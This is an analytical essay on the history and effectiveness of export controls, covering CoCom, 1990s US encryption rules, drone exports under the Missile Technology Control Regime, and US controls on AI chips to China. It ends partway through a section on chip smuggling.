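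The Soviets obtained a great deal of Western technology despite CoCom. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to acquire foreign technology. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that open and secret intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had acquired.

Western technology was harder for the Soviet Union to use than to obtain. Installing unfamiliar equipment could make managers miss their production quotas. Hanson describes managers at a chemical plant who made British exporters expand an instruction to open a valve, specifying that it be turned three times counterclockwise with both hands. Galeev and Sastry found similar waste in computing, where a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM machine. Lind and Mastanduno therefore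 think the economic system held the Soviet Union back more than CoCom did.

That is probably right, but the two causes are hard to separate. A legal buyer can ask the manufacturer for training, repairs and spare parts, while someone with a smuggled machine often has to manage alone. The embargo may therefore have caused some of what looks like Soviet incompetence.

Western officials also sometimes exaggerated the importance of particular items. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose 1988 study Gallagher and colleagues summarise, found that officials overstated Soviet difficulties with ball bearings and the importance of missile technology acquired from the West. Soviet engineers had learned much from German experts after the war. They also designed guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles that needed less computing power than American ones. If MacKenzie is right, even the notorious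 Bryant Grinder sale may have mattered less than its critics thought.

Galeev and Sastry judge CoCom more favourably, writing that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". But they offer little direct evidence of what the Soviet Union would have achieved without CoCom, and they later call its results mixed. Like Lind and Mastanduno, they accept that the West kept its lead and that enforcement was poor. The two pairs differ mainly on how much of the lead was due to the controls.

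Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this history as a warning about today's American controls on chips for China. They argue that controls spread to more and more goods, which weakens enforcement and encourages noncompliance; that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union; and that it caused bitter disputes among allies even though conditions for cooperation were unusually good.

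The evidence for the last two is strong, but controls did not always expand. CoCom shortened its lists three times in the 1950s, and around the end of the Cold War the United States supported replacing the long industrial list with a much shorter core list. Expansion came mainly from Washington in the late 1970s and 1980s, when US officials began to control manufacturing know-how as well as products and used trade restrictions to punish Soviet conduct in Afghanistan and Poland. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it concentrated on goods of clear military importance. This suggests that a group of suppliers can keep its list short, at least while its strongest member wants to.

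The costs to the United States are also uncertain. American goods exports fell from 8.2% of national income in 1980 to 5.2% in 1986, which Gallagher and colleagues blame on the Reagan administration's export controls. Foreign customers turned to other suppliers to avoid the restrictions, but the controls cannot account for the whole fall, because the dollar also rose steeply in the first half of the decade and made American goods more expensive abroad.

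### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its target when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology and has 42 members, including Russia and other former Soviet-bloc countries. Most of the founders were worried about countries such as Iran and North Korea, but the arrangement names no country as a target.

Members maintain a common list and exchange information about their exports. Each decides for itself whether to approve a sale, whereas CoCom's members needed the others' permission for their more sensitive goods. The arrangement is therefore meant mostly to show members who is selling what, and one member can legitimately make a sale that another has refused.

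Even exchanging information requires some trust, and that trust has since disappeared. As relations with the West worsened, Russia obstructed updates to the list, kept selling sensitive items to unstable places and used the information it received for intelligence gathering. China, now a major supplier of advanced technology, has never joined.

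## Encryption software: US export controls in the 1990s

CoCom's members controlled encryption as a munition, and the United States continued to do so after the group disbanded in 1994. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of history its main users were governments and armies, whose messages other governments tried to intercept. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, reproduces a State Department official's explanation of the controls. The official feared that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications from American intelligence.

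*Encryption Export Controls* (Congressional Research Service, 2001) describes how the State Department licensed exports of encryption software while it was classified as a munition. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Exporters could not challenge the classification in court, and officials did not have to consider whether similar products were available abroad.

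Controls depended mainly on the length of the key, which is a string of bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. It also allowed exports of some software with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's own standard, to banks and to foreign subsidiaries under American control. Americans could use keys of any length at home. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. It would need far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key, a length some products already used.

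The 40-bit limit let American firms sell encryption software abroad but kept it weak enough for a well-equipped agency to read foreign customers' messages. According to the *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls*, the encryption controls did not cover products that only confirmed a user's identity. This exemption fits the government's concern with secret communication.

### Programs that anyone could copy

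A foreigner could get an encryption program just by having someone send a copy, whereas the Soviet Union had needed a Japanese exporter, false paperwork and a ship to get Toshiba's milling machines. The US government therefore counted posting a program on the internet as an export, unless the person posting it took precautions to keep foreigners out.

Stopping the export of encryption programs would not have kept the knowledge behind them in the United States, because cryptographers publish their methods. When the US government invited proposals for a successor to DES, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad, according to the George Washington University survey *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). The government chose Rijndael, a Belgian design.

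The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. The State Department allowed the engineer Philip Karn to export a book containing encryption programs but refused to let him export a disk with the same code. A federal court accepted the government's argument that a disk made the code easier for foreign intelligence services to use. The disk was easier to use, but anyone with the book could type the programs in.

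The best-known program to escape the controls was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released free in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann but dropped it in 1996 without charging him. Convicting him could not have recalled the copies already abroad. By 1999 an Argentine government website was linking to PGP downloads, according to the references in Hoffman and colleagues' survey.

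### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and, before publishing it, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. The department said he needed one for the program, a plain-English version of it and his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld a later decision in the plaintiff's favour by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that there was no deadline once a case reached the President, and that no court could review the decision. A licensing scheme with clear criteria and prompt judicial review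 might therefore have survived. The dissenting judge thought controlling the export of source code was closer to regulating conduct than speech, because most people use it to protect messages and seldom to express ideas.

The ruling lasted less than five months. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999 to rehear the case, two weeks after the government announced it would relax the controls. In February 2000 the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code. In other courts, Karn had lost his case. Peter Junger, a law professor, lost his in 1998, but another appeals court revived it in April 2000. That court held that source code was protected speech but left open whether national security could justify the restriction. The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but none produced a final appeals ruling striking down the controls.

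### Clipper and the spare keys

The Clinton administration also looked for a way to permit strong encryption and still be able to read encrypted communications. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held a copy of the key, an arrangement called key escrow. The chip attracted few buyers.

The administration then tried a version with a smaller role for government. Reinsch (1996), the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, described it to the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. Private companies would hold the spare keys and release them to police under a court's authority, though some large companies could hold their own. Participation would be voluntary at home, but exporters who joined would get easier terms.

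A spare key was a condition of sale, like inspections at an imported reactor, and a buyer could avoid it by finding a supplier that did not require one. Reinsch recognised this and wanted other governments to adopt the same system. Foreign companies advertised that they did not require a spare key. Estonia's Cybernetica promised "no backdoors", and Germany's Utimaco guaranteed that no government required it to deposit keys.

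American firms suffered even when their products had no spare key. A working group advising the President reported in 1998 that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that every American encryption product had a back door. That year the administration stopped requiring firms to promise key recovery in return for permission to export 56-bit products.

The major producing countries all controlled encryption exports to some extent, so a suppliers' cartel of a sort existed, but their rules differed greatly. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, which their common rules had left unrestricted. Even so, Cybernetica advertised in 1999 that Estonian law let it export strong encryption almost anywhere.

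### The retreat, 1996–2000

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. A former deputy secretary of state chaired the committee that wrote it, and some members came from the intelligence community. The committee concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. Tech Monitor reported that the committee wanted the export controls relaxed as quickly as possible, but Hoffman and colleagues describe more cautious advice, which was to allow DES exports at once and then relax the remaining controls progressively without eliminating them.

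The government moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department that November. Goods on the Commerce list were normally subject to a foreign-availability test, but the order that made the change, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), exempted encryption from it. Clinton declared that American exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. This is plausible because a foreign program that few people install may obstruct eavesdroppers less than strong encryption in software that millions already use.

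The limits then rose in stages:

| Date | What American firms could export, outside embargoed countries |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Generally 40-bit keys, with exceptions such as DES for banks |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys for firms that agreed to develop key recovery within two years; any length with key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise; any length for more customers, including insurers and American firms' subsidiaries |
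| January 2000 | Any length to non-government customers, and retail products to almost anyone, after a technical review |

Congress was also pressing for change. A bill to end most of the controls had 258 co-sponsors in 1999, a majority of the House, although two House committees approved much more restrictive versions. Pressure from industry, Congress and the courts all favored looser controls, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

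According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government continued to review products before sale and to require reports on exports and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments and armed forces. It could no longer refuse most sales, but it still learned what American firms were selling.

### What the surveys of foreign products proved

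Critics of the controls had long argued that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. To test this claim, an American company, Trusted Information Systems, kept a list of foreign encryption products from 1993. By December 1997 the company had found 656 foreign products in 29 countries, and 963 American ones. Hoffman and colleagues updated the foreign list in 1999. They found most of the new products by searching the web, but also posted requests for information on newsgroups and mailing lists and looked through trade magazines.

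After three weeks they had 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, including 139 from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 used an algorithm they classed as strong, such as Triple DES or the Swiss-developed IDEA. They also counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products.

The survey shows that there were many foreign suppliers, but it is weaker evidence of growth. Hoffman and colleagues describe the 149 additions as new to the market since December 1997, but their searches may also have turned up older products that the earlier list had missed. *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* (The Intercept, 2016) reports that a similar survey in 2016 found at least 865 products worldwide, more than 500 of them foreign. That foreign count was lower than the 1999 one, although foreign encryption had almost certainly not shrunk,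 so such totals depend heavily on what researchers look for and count.

The 1999 survey is also weak evidence that foreign products were equivalent. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American quality "comparable" on average, based on products their laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years, but they published no test results. A product can advertise an algorithm without implementing it properly. When the NSA examined 28 foreign products for a study completed in 1995, it found some less secure than advertised. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since the NSA wanted to keep the controls and Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against them, helped pay for the 1999 survey.

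Hoffman and colleagues also did not measure how many people used the products, but they did describe nine foreign companies. Israel's Check Point claimed more than 30,000 customers, and Finland's Data Fellows listed NASA and the US Air Force among its customers. These claims came from the companies themselves, but they suggest that at least some of the foreign products were in real use.

### Did American firms lose the market?

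In an essay for the Washington think tank CEPA, technology-policy specialist James Lewis claims, without giving figures, that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended, and that the Americans then recovered and came to dominate internet software.

The German company Brokat is the best example in support of his view. It started in 1994 and sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European internet-banking market, according to the President's advisers, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The controls gave Brokat customers whom American firms could not serve, and it went on to sell them other things. Some American companies responded by buying foreign encryption expertise and keeping it abroad, where American export rules did not restrict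 it.

Brokat's software added strong encryption to the weak American browser that the customer already had, rather than replacing it. The American companies kept the browser market, but their product no longer gave eavesdroppers the access that the 40-bit limit was meant to preserve.

Lewis's claim looks doubtful for the wider software market. Citing the 1995 study, Reinsch reported that American companies made the overwhelming majority of word processors, databases and similar programs with encryption, and had few viable foreign competitors. He called the effect of the controls on these producers "minimal so far". Specialist security firms were worse off, because they faced British, German and Israeli rivals and many could not sell abroad at all. Only 36 of about 200 companies answered the study's questionnaire, which weakens its findings.

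Industry forecasts were much gloomier. A news story that Bridges (1996) circulated on a mailing list reported an estimate that the controls could cost American companies up to 30% of $200 billion in computer-system sales in 2000. Encryption software made up only 1–3% of the software market at the time, so the estimate assumes that many customers would reject whole computer systems because of their encryption. The government relaxed the controls in January 2000, before anyone could test the forecast.

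### Delay, and the harm that officials feared

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, conclude that the controls failed because knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software, and they see the same problem in open-weight AI models. The controls did fail to keep strong encryption from people determined to get it, since anyone who was could have it by the mid-1990s. They were more successful at delaying its arrival in the programs most people used.

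Reinsch told the Senate that producers designed the vast majority of general-purpose programs to qualify for export, usually with keys of 40 bits or less. Companies found it impractical to make separate versions for home and abroad, so the limit also weakened some products that Americans used. The Commerce Department acknowledged that export controls were slowing the growth of the international market in its announcement of the 1995 study, reprinted in FAS's *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products*. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by civil-liberties campaigners who opposed the controls, likewise calls them the "most powerful obstacle" to the spread of encryption.

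No one knows how many years the export controls delayed strong encryption. Customers chose a spreadsheet or word processor mainly for what it did, according to Reinsch, so producers might have been slow to add strong encryption anyway. The delay also left users less secure, because other eavesdroppers could also break a key short enough for the NSA to break.

The loss of control was a serious failure only if the harm officials feared occurred. In 2016 some American law-enforcement officials were still complaining that unbreakable encryption interfered with lawful surveillance, The Intercept reported. They had probably lost some evidence, but they were seeking new powers, and their complaints do not show how much. The effect on intelligence agencies is mostly secret. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggest that the agency found ways around much commercial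 encryption.

The relaxation of export controls in 2000 can account for only part of any harm, because terrorists who were careful about secrecy could already use PGP or a foreign product. The change mattered most to people who used whatever encryption came with their software. These included criminals too careless to look for anything better, as well as the banks, businesses and private citizens the National Research Council had wanted to protect.

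## Armed drones: American refusals and other countries' sales

Armed drones are easier to withhold from a buyer than encryption software. The larger models can circle for many hours while a crew on the ground watches through their cameras and fires their missiles. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), a Foreign Affairs essay that Al Majalla republished. The United States restricted its drone exports under a missile agreement it had helped write.

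### How a missile agreement came to cover drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in April 1987, when the United States, Canada, Japan and four West European countries agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. It now has 35 members and also covers the delivery of chemical and biological weapons. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it relies on voluntary guidelines, and any member can block a change to them.

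The guidelines divide exports into two categories, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes:

- Category I includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever their purpose, and approve them only on "rare occasions". They may not export factories for making them at all.
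- Category II includes unmanned aircraft that can fly 300 kilometres but carry less. Members have more freedom to approve these.

The MTCR lists target and reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles. That made sense in 1987, when most drones either flew one-way missions to test missiles or made short surveillance flights. The Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, returns to base like any other aircraft, but it far exceeds both limits, so the guidelines class it with ballistic missiles. The guidelines do not cover manned aircraft, so the United States could sell a country an F-16 fighter more easily than a Reaper, although the F-16 is much faster and carries more weapons.

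By 2025 the United States had exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all MTCR members. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration, complained in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that most members treated the MTCR's presumption against such exports, which a good reason can overcome, as a simple prohibition.

### Other suppliers

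The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks the arms trade, recorded 294 transfers of military drones between 2001 and 2023. Five countries made 275 of them:

| Supplier | Relation to the MTCR | Recorded transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Not a member, but says it follows the guidelines | 101 |
| United States | Founding member | 82 |
| Turkey | Member | 42 |
| China | Not a member, but says it follows the guidelines | 39 |
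| Iran | Outside | 11 |

The table counts deals rather than aircraft and includes unarmed surveillance drones, so the American figure is high even though, by Horowitz and colleagues' count, the United States exported armed drones only to France between 2011 and 2019. Israel sold to the most countries, 39, and often offered to make drones jointly with them. But it had no diplomatic relations with many Middle Eastern states, so it could not serve some of the keenest buyers.

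China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines and says its export models fall just short of Category I. The Wing Loong II, for instance, has an advertised weapons load of about 480 kilograms. But according to the Congressional Research Service, journalists and outside experts have identified China as an exporter of Category I drones. Even if China's account is accurate, the limit made little difference to buyers, because a typical drone-launched missile weighs around 50 kilograms and a drone can carry several while staying well below a threshold meant for nuclear warheads.

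Chinese drones also cost 50–75% less than similar American ones and came with fewer conditions. A 2015 American policy required buyers to obey international law and not to use military drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general whom Horowitz and colleagues quote in Al Majalla, considered it a major advantage that China made no demands about other governments' internal policies.

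### Three buyers Washington refused

Pakistan wanted armed Predators, the Reaper's predecessor, but the United States would not supply them. Between 2011 and 2019 China sold Pakistan 53 Wing Loongs, 50 CH-3s and ten CH-4s, and helped it build its own drone, the Burraq, which Pakistan used for targeted killings. Pakistan was not entirely satisfied, as it had to keep buying Chinese AR-1 missiles for the CH-4 despite their high failure rate. In 2021 it turned to Turkey as a second source.

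In 2014 the United States refused to sell Jordan even an unarmed Predator. Jordan bought armed CH-4Bs from China instead, and put six of them up for sale in 2019. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was offered an American drone, the Predator XP, which its manufacturer had designed without weapons to satisfy the export rules. The UAE agreed to buy some in 2013, but it got its armed drones from China, first the Wing Loong and from about 2017 the Wing Loong II. Air Force Times' *How Washington’s drone policy is catching up to reality* names Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iraq as other American partners that bought from China, and gives repeated American rejections as the reason many countries in the region looked elsewhere.

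Jordan's and Pakistan's complaints suggest that Chinese drones might have failed the American test of foreign availability, which requires a product of comparable quality. But a government that cannot buy a Reaper needs only a drone good enough to use against insurgents with few air defences.

### The spread of the Turkish TB2

Turkey had also failed to get armed drones from Washington, and developed the Bayraktar TB2 at home. The TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, which puts it well outside Category I, so Turkey could export it without breaking the MTCR's rules. By 2023 Turkey had sold military drones of all kinds to 30 countries, while China had sold them to 19.

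In 2019 Turkey supplied TB2s, pilots, training and electronic-warfare equipment to the government in Tripoli, which was losing a civil war. It did so despite a United Nations arms embargo on Libya, and Tripoli offered concessions on offshore oil and gas in return. The government's forces drove back the assault on the city. The following year, Azerbaijan used Turkish drones against Armenian tanks and artillery. Chinese exports had tailed off by March 2025 because Turkey had taken over the market, according to *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), a report by Drone Wars UK, a group critical of drone warfare.

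Pakistan also bought the larger Akinci from Turkey in 2022. Baykar, the manufacturer, advertises a payload of 1,500 kilograms, three times the Category I threshold. If the aircraft can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, Turkey, an MTCR member, was selling Category I drones to a country outside the group.

Turkey does try to control what its customers do with its drones. Its officials say that exported drones have GPS trackers, which would reveal an unauthorised resale, and a "kill switch" to prevent their use against Turkey. Some models fire only Turkish-made guided rockets. These measures protect Turkey's interests, but they might not stop a buyer from carrying out attacks that the United States would have forbidden.

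### What changed when China began to export

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, examined whether China's arrival as a supplier changed which countries got armed drones. They recorded which countries pursued or obtained armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019, and tested several explanations, including security threats such as terrorism, the type of government and the desire for status. Until 2010, the type of government had no statistically significant effect. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies both to pursue and to obtain armed drones. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's exports, which made drones easier to get, mainly for non-democracies. They also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, so part of the demand had little to do with security threats.

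According to their essay in Al Majalla, 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of them bought from China. Nine of those 11 were non-democracies when they first acquired the drones. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them.

The finding for the years before 2011 is weak evidence that the type of government did not matter then. Only three countries had armed drones, all of them democracies, which is too few to reveal much of a pattern in who obtained them. Around 2011, uprisings and civil wars also spread across the Arab world, and governments everywhere had by then watched the United States use drones for a decade. A statistical model can allow for terrorism and war, but it cannot easily separate the effect of China's arrival as a seller from everything else that was changing.

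China's customers provide better evidence that supply mattered. *The Sky's the Limit* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, lists Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt as the main importers of Chinese armed drones. Only Pakistan is a major buyer of Chinese weapons in general. The other three usually bought arms elsewhere, so they probably chose Chinese drones because they could not get the ones they preferred.

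This does not show that American refusals caused 11 countries to get armed drones. The MTCR had restricted American exports since 1987, and the change after 2010 was that someone else was selling. Some of the 11 would probably have found another supplier or built their own. The data also cannot show what would have happened if the United States had sold freely. The same countries might have bought Reapers, and armed drones would then have spread just as widely, but under conditions set by the United States.

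### The United States loosens its rules

The United States first tried to change the rule for everyone. In March 2018 it proposed that members treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which would have covered the Reaper but not cruise missiles. By Ford's count, members discussed the idea at five meetings of technical experts and two full meetings. Some held out, and Ford complained that a single country could block even the most sensible reform.

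On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the 800-kilometre threshold alone. Ford insisted that this was consistent with the guidelines, because they leave each decision to the exporting government and the United States was only explaining when it would consider the presumption overcome. He had a good legal case, but the United States had asked its partners for permission, failed to get it and gone ahead, which was bound to make the common rule less of a constraint on the others. President Biden kept the policy.

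By that November the administration had notified Congress of armed-drone sales to Taiwan and the UAE. The United States later agreed to supply Taiwan and India, and in March 2025 it approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, to Qatar. But Reuters (2025) still listed the UAE among the countries that had struggled to acquire the best American drones.

On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports the way it reviews fighter aircraft exports. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an official who wanted America to be the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The change removed an obstacle to Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9s. But the United States was still withholding large drones from Ukraine because it feared that Russia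 might capture the technology.

The United States loosened its export controls on smaller drones in 2026. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 13 August allows exporters to send most drones with less than three hours' endurance and a range under 300 kilometres to most countries without a licence. The previous endurance limit was 30 minutes. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* notes that the rule covers items once considered sensitive that are now available worldwide. The Category I thresholds remain, as do restrictions on military buyers and on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment.

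### Influence over users, or one restraint fewer

Supporters of the new policy argue that refusals no longer protected anyone. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American airpower think tank, wrote that the restrictions were pushing security partners towards China, which gained influence and intelligence by selling to them. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, had already recommended treating drones more like ordinary aircraft, but only for close partners that accepted principles for using them properly. An American sale gives Washington some control. France at one point needed American permission to deploy its Reapers, and Washington can withhold parts and ammunition from a buyer that breaks the terms.

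That control is weaker over a country that already owns Chinese or Turkish drones, because it can use those for any mission the Americans would forbid. The sales to Taiwan and India also did not test the argument about China, since neither country was likely to buy armed drones from Beijing. The Gulf states are a better test. The United States will have gained influence over how they fight if they stop buying Chinese drones once they can have American ones, but if they buy both, it will mainly have added to their arsenals.

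E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* accepts that the MTCR helped China enter the drone market, but predicts that relaxing it will bring in more drones and intensify armed conflict. In 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that an exception for drones could also make it easier to justify one for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, which armies are using more and more too. That could weaken the agreement's controls on missiles, which have been more successful than those on drones. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* reports that the agreement has been credited with slowing or stopping missile programmes.

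American refusals were probably the strictest restraint on the market, but China also restricts sales. It has cut off drone supplies to countries at war, including Ukraine, and on 19 October 2026 it announced new licensing rules, effective from 18 November. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) lists autopilots, engines, some complete aircraft and the technology to make them among the items that will need a licence. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) describes the rules as stricter for higher-risk items and easier for common civilian ones. The three-hour endurance limit matches the one that the United States adopted in August. But China's commerce ministry promises to approve any application that meets its requirements, and China can still license sales to buyers that Washington has refused.

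## AI chips: US controls, smuggling, rented computing and Chinese production

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best AI chips have no equally good substitute, whereas a government that cannot get an American Reaper can buy a Turkish or Chinese drone that does much of the same work. This is because a handful of firms in the United States and allied countries carry out the hardest steps in making the best chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used that position to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, who have made up part of the shortfall by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and buying Chinese ones.

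### Where suppliers are few

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography, and a shorter wavelength allows finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The older deep-ultraviolet machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

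An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without enough HBM, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | Suppliers in China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | None on the market |
| Leading-edge manufacture | TSMC (most of the best AI chips), Samsung, Intel | SMIC, with deep-ultraviolet machines |
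| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, still catching up |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and others | Huawei, Cambricon and others |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller operators | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and others |

EUV lithography machines are the strongest chokepoint. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China, and the United States also has some influence because ASML makes the light source in San Diego. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

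Chip manufacturing and memory production also have few suppliers, and those outside China are in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. The United States regulates the foreign suppliers partly through "foreign direct product" rules, which claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. Most of Nvidia's rivals depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD faces the same controls, even though chip design looks more competitive. Huawei can partly avoid these controls by using the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

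Cloud computing has no chokepoint, because any company with enough money and electricity can fill a building in almost any country with chips and rent them out.

### American rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first AI chip rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, but covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800 in China, which were as powerful as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly.

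A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by replacing the connection test with one based on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the revision also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were using intermediaries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed below the new limits but had enough memory to be useful for running finished models.

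BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832. The figures below for the H200, B200 and B300 come from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and the others follow from manufacturers' or analysts' specifications.

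| Chip | Approximate TPP | Position in China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | The US has offered licences since 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | Chinese |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | Chinese |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | The US has considered licences since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | The US does not allow sales |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | The US does not allow sales |

TPP leaves out memory and software, so it understates the H20 and probably overstates the Huawei chips.

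In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. In January 2025 the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required export licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

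US policy on chip sales to China wavered, for example over Nvidia's H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending that October.

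In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. BIS would judge each application separately, exports to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and the chips had to be tested in the United States. Few sales followed. In February Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts, but that Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports. In November The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) still described the permitted shipments as limited.

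China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, because it refines most of the world's supply. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. China announced broad controls on rare earths in October. The two governments then agreed a truce, and BIS (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026. PRIA's *Federal Inmate Loses Export Privileges From Prison Cell* lists a further suspension, until 10 January 2027. While the rule is suspended, a blacklisted company can often buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list.

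The latest American rule, from November 2026, deals with both smuggling and rented computing. It took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 19 November, according to both BIS and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that it took effect immediately on 16 November, but that was the day officials filed the text for public inspection.

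### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In 2025 researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving, but the median suggests an organised trade in servers as well as individuals carrying chips in suitcases.

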